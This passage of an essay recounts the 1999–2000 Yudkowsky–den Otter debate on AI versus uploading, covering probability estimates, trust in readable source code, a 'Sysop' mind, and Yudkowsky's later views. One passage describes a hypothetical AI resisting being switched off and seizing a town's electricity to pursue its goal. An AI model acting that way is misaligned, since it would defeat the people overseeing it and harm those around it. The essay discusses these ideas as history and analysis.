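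Yudkowsky also suspected that sufficiently intelligent minds would all discover the same truth about what to do, wherever they started. If he was right, it would make no difference in the long run whether the first superhuman mind began as a kind nurse or as a program, and the danger would lie in the early stage, when a half-improved mind might run amok. He recognized that this was uncertain, and wrote that people had to weigh that danger against the possibility that a mind's starting point matters permanently. Anyone who thinks it does has a much stronger reason to start with a kind person.

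Yudkowsky also objected that uploading would come too late. In July 1999, he expected nanotechnology around 2015, superhuman AI around 2020 and uploading around 2040, or 2060 for ordinary people. He feared that nanotechnology would let one person in a laboratory destroy the world with self-replicating weapons. Waiting for uploading instead of AI would mean surviving twenty more years of that danger. Den Otter pointed out that the world had lived with nuclear weapons for more than fifty years without a nuclear war. He also thought people could escape nanotechnology by moving into space but could not hide from a superhuman AI.

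How much the delay matters depends on the yearly risk. The earlier figures gave a 20 per cent chance of a good outcome from uploads and 10 per cent from AI. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year from 2015 onwards of a war that kills everybody, humanity has a 77 per cent chance of lasting until 2020 but only a 28 per cent chance of lasting until 2040. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 7.7 per cent with AI and about 5.5 per cent with uploads, so Yudkowsky is right. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the figures are 9.5 and 15.6 per cent, and den Otter is right. The two plans are equally good at a yearly risk of about 3.4 per cent. The weapons expected to make such a war possible did not exist by the end of 2015.

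### Whether anyone could read a designed mind

Yudkowsky wrote that he would not trust any mind unless he could see its source code, and that he would trust Elisson over himself. He said he knew how human motivation works and how Elisson's would work. The comparison favored Elisson because he was judging human minds by their known faults and Elisson only by its design. Nobody had built Elisson, and the flaws in most programs don't show until someone runs them.

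Den Otter had two good answers. First, an AI would begin as a flawed human creation, so he saw no reason to trust it more than the people who wrote it. Second, he told Yudkowsky in December 1999 that Yudkowsky was probably clever enough to hide almost anything in source code, so it would "all come down to trust" again. He granted that Yudkowsky deserved more trust than most people.

Suppose an engineer builds a mind to govern a town and publishes its million lines of code, which only she and two colleagues can understand. The townspeople would never have chosen her as their ruler, but they now have to trust her account of the mind's goals. Reading the code protects the people who can understand it, but it protects everyone else only if some of those people are honest and independent of her.

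The mind would also rewrite itself, so it would soon no longer be running the code that people had checked. Yudkowsky therefore needed something like Bostrom's argument that a rational mind preserves its goals. Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI did not decide to kill people within the first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter replied that a few hours are nothing compared with the billions of years ahead, and that the AI might malfunction at any time during them.

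Den Otter's claim that with uploading "you know more or less what you can expect" was weaker, since he had himself warned that an altruist might turn genocidal. We can predict a good deal about what a person will do from her history, but much less once she has changed as drastically as he expected.

If people insisted on AI, den Otter wanted them to build several and act only on a majority vote, as some aircraft do with their computers. Yudkowsky objected that minds with the same architecture would share the same faults. The objection also applies to den Otter's plan, because a thousand uploaded people would all have human minds. If great speed or power drives human minds mad, the altruists among them may go mad too.

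The two came close to an agreement. Den Otter offered to help if Yudkowsky would write an AI specifically to upload people. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, proposed a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator of a computer network, that would let den Otter upload and do almost anything except harm others. Yudkowsky assured him that he would feel no less free unless he wanted to violate other people's rights. Den Otter replied that he would be carrying part of a prison around in his head.

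### The quarrel over selfishness

Den Otter and Yudkowsky each accused the other of mistaking a human peculiarity for a feature of all intelligence. Den Otter thought that evolution gave people altruism and honour because they were weak and had to cooperate. He argued that a superhuman mind that needed nobody would drop these traits but stay selfish, since it would have to survive to do anything else. Yudkowsky called selfishness "wholly human" and altruism "the default state of intelligence".

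Yudkowsky and den Otter meant different things by altruism. Yudkowsky meant making the correct choice without giving special weight to oneself, rather than sympathy or love. Den Otter reasonably replied that this was just common sense and asked him to use another word.

Yudkowsky had the stronger logical argument. He restated den Otter's claim as "for all goals, survival is a subgoal" and gave a counterexample: someone who wants to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die in a raid on the enemies of pleasure. Survival helps with most goals, but that does not make it a goal in itself. Yudkowsky added in January 2000 that if becoming superhuman might wipe out his concern for others, it might equally wipe out his concern for himself. Den Otter would then gain nothing by becoming superhuman first, because the resulting mind might not preserve him.

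In reply, den Otter called altruism merely a means to survival. Yudkowsky pointed out that genes spread by leaving descendants, however long their carriers live, so altruism and selfishness are separate adaptations and neither is a means to the other. This fits Hamilton's explanation of why parents make sacrifices for their children. An upload would therefore start with both, and nobody had shown which would last longer.

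Den Otter's fear is still reasonable without this argument, however. A mind built only to make trains run on time would have no self-regard, but it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could not run the trains. It would also have a reason to take the town's electricity if the trains needed it. For the residents, this would be much like living beside a selfish mind.

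Yudkowsky openly accepted the risk. He wrote that he would not mind if such minds killed him because he was no longer needed for their shared goals. His altruism offered little comfort to people who did mind. Charles Stross, who joined the debate late, thought both men too gloomy. He expected early uploads to have more than enough computing material, perhaps for many years, and asked where "this paranoia" was coming from.

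### What the percentages measured

In July 1999, Yudkowsky claimed that working on AI was ten times better than working on uploading. He compared den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload, which he put at 1 per cent at most, with the chance that AI would be benevolent, which he put at 10 per cent or more.

The 1 per cent figure is den Otter's own chance of being among the first to upload, whereas the 10 per cent figure is the chance that AI leads to a good outcome for everybody. Den Otter might miss his place and still live, if the people who did upload were kind. If they are as likely to be kind as an AI, and he is certain to survive if he gets a place, his chance of survival is 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.1) = 10.9 per cent, slightly better than with AI. AI is ten times better only if the uploads would show outsiders no mercy. Yudkowsky had some reason to assume this, since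 den Otter kept insisting that superhuman minds would be ruthless, but den Otter was also counting on the altruists.

The two men used several other figures, and 50 per cent alone had three meanings.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yudkowsky, July 1999 | One man's best chance of being among the first six uploads |
| 10% | Yudkowsky, July 1999 | The lowest likely chance that AI is benevolent |
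| 50% | Yudkowsky, July 1999 | His usual guess that superhuman minds are benevolent |
| Over 10% | Den Otter, July 1999 | Everyone's chance of surviving if many people upload together |
| Up to 50% | Den Otter, July 1999 | The uploaded people's own chance of surviving |
| 50% | Den Otter, January 2000 | Humanity's chance of surviving AI, assumed for the sake of discussion |
| 30% | Yudkowsky, March 2000 | The chance that AI turns out well |
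| 0.1% | Yudkowsky, March 2000 | One person's chance of benefiting from a group upload of a thousand |

None of these estimates came from data. Yudkowsky called his 50 per cent estimate a coin-flip, and said that on some days he thought 10 per cent and on others 70. Den Otter privately put the risk of extinction by AI well above the 50 per cent he used in discussion. He also noted that people might survive but live badly, because a superhuman mind might keep them alive in some dismal simulation.

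When den Otter asked where 30 and 0.1 per cent came from, Yudkowsky said he had pulled the 30 "out of thin air". The 0.1 came from counting one winner among a thousand people. Den Otter replied that the 30 could then be any number, including one below 0.1. The 0.1 was no better supported, since it assumed that only one upload could win, and den Otter's plan was for many of them to survive together.

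### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky began to revise his position soon after the debate. In September 2000 he took a break from his design for a superhuman AI to write what he expected to be a short paper on making one friendly. He announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that by the following April the paper was more than twice as long as the rest of the design.

During the debate, Yudkowsky had said that his first allegiance was not to humanity, and that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he made benefiting humans and not harming them the purpose of the design, and no longer left it to a superhuman mind to discover whether people were worth preserving.

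He still held his view of selfishness, and now explained it more carefully. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so each human mind puts itself at the centre of its goals. In a designed mind, such a centre is "something that's added", so designers who leave it out have nothing to suppress. He imagined someone punching a young AI on the nose. The AI might work out that hitting back would serve its goals, but it would not feel personally attacked and would have no reason to give itself an instinct for revenge.

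If a complicated instinct such as revenge does not appear in a program by itself, affection does not either. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought programmers could make up for this by building a mind that understood what people mean by friendliness and could correct its makers' mistakes. If they failed, the mind would lack human kindness as well as human vices.

He also kept promoting the Sysop. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) describes a talk he gave to five people at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. The audience objected strongly but cheerfully, and the post adds that even a benevolent dictator is a dictator.

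By the early 2010s, many researchers at the institute that had published *Creating Friendly AI* wished that uploads could come first. They worried that the neuroscience needed for uploading would let somebody build a machine loosely modelled on the brain, without human emotions or a human upbringing, before anyone could copy a person accurately. Yudkowsky's old objection about timing therefore still applied, but these researchers now regretted that it did.

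In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI. They favour using the time to make people more intelligent, so that somebody might be able to solve the problem. In 1999 Yudkowsky had told den Otter that slowing AI down was like trying to steer a car by shooting out its tyres. He now wants the delay that den Otter wanted, but for everyone's sake rather than to secure a place among the first uploads.

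Yudkowsky's old preference for a designed mind depended most on the belief that people would be able to read it. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers now grow AIs by training and do not write out their motives. Engineers can see every number inside such a system without knowing its motives. Yudkowsky's 1999 rule was to trust no mind whose source code he could not read, and that rule counts against the AIs that companies now build. He also no longer hopes that intelligence leads by default to doing what is right, or claims that the fastest route to superhuman AI is humanity's best chance.

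Yudkowsky's support for augmentation is less of a reversal. In August 1999, he carefully distinguished it from uploading and said he was "real big on IA", but he valued it as a way to build AI sooner. He now hopes that smarter people will keep others from building AI until they know how to do so safely. This requires much less of human nature than den Otter's plan did, because a researcher whose intelligence has been raised somewhat has to remain sane and decent for only one career, in her own body and among colleagues who can still overrule her.
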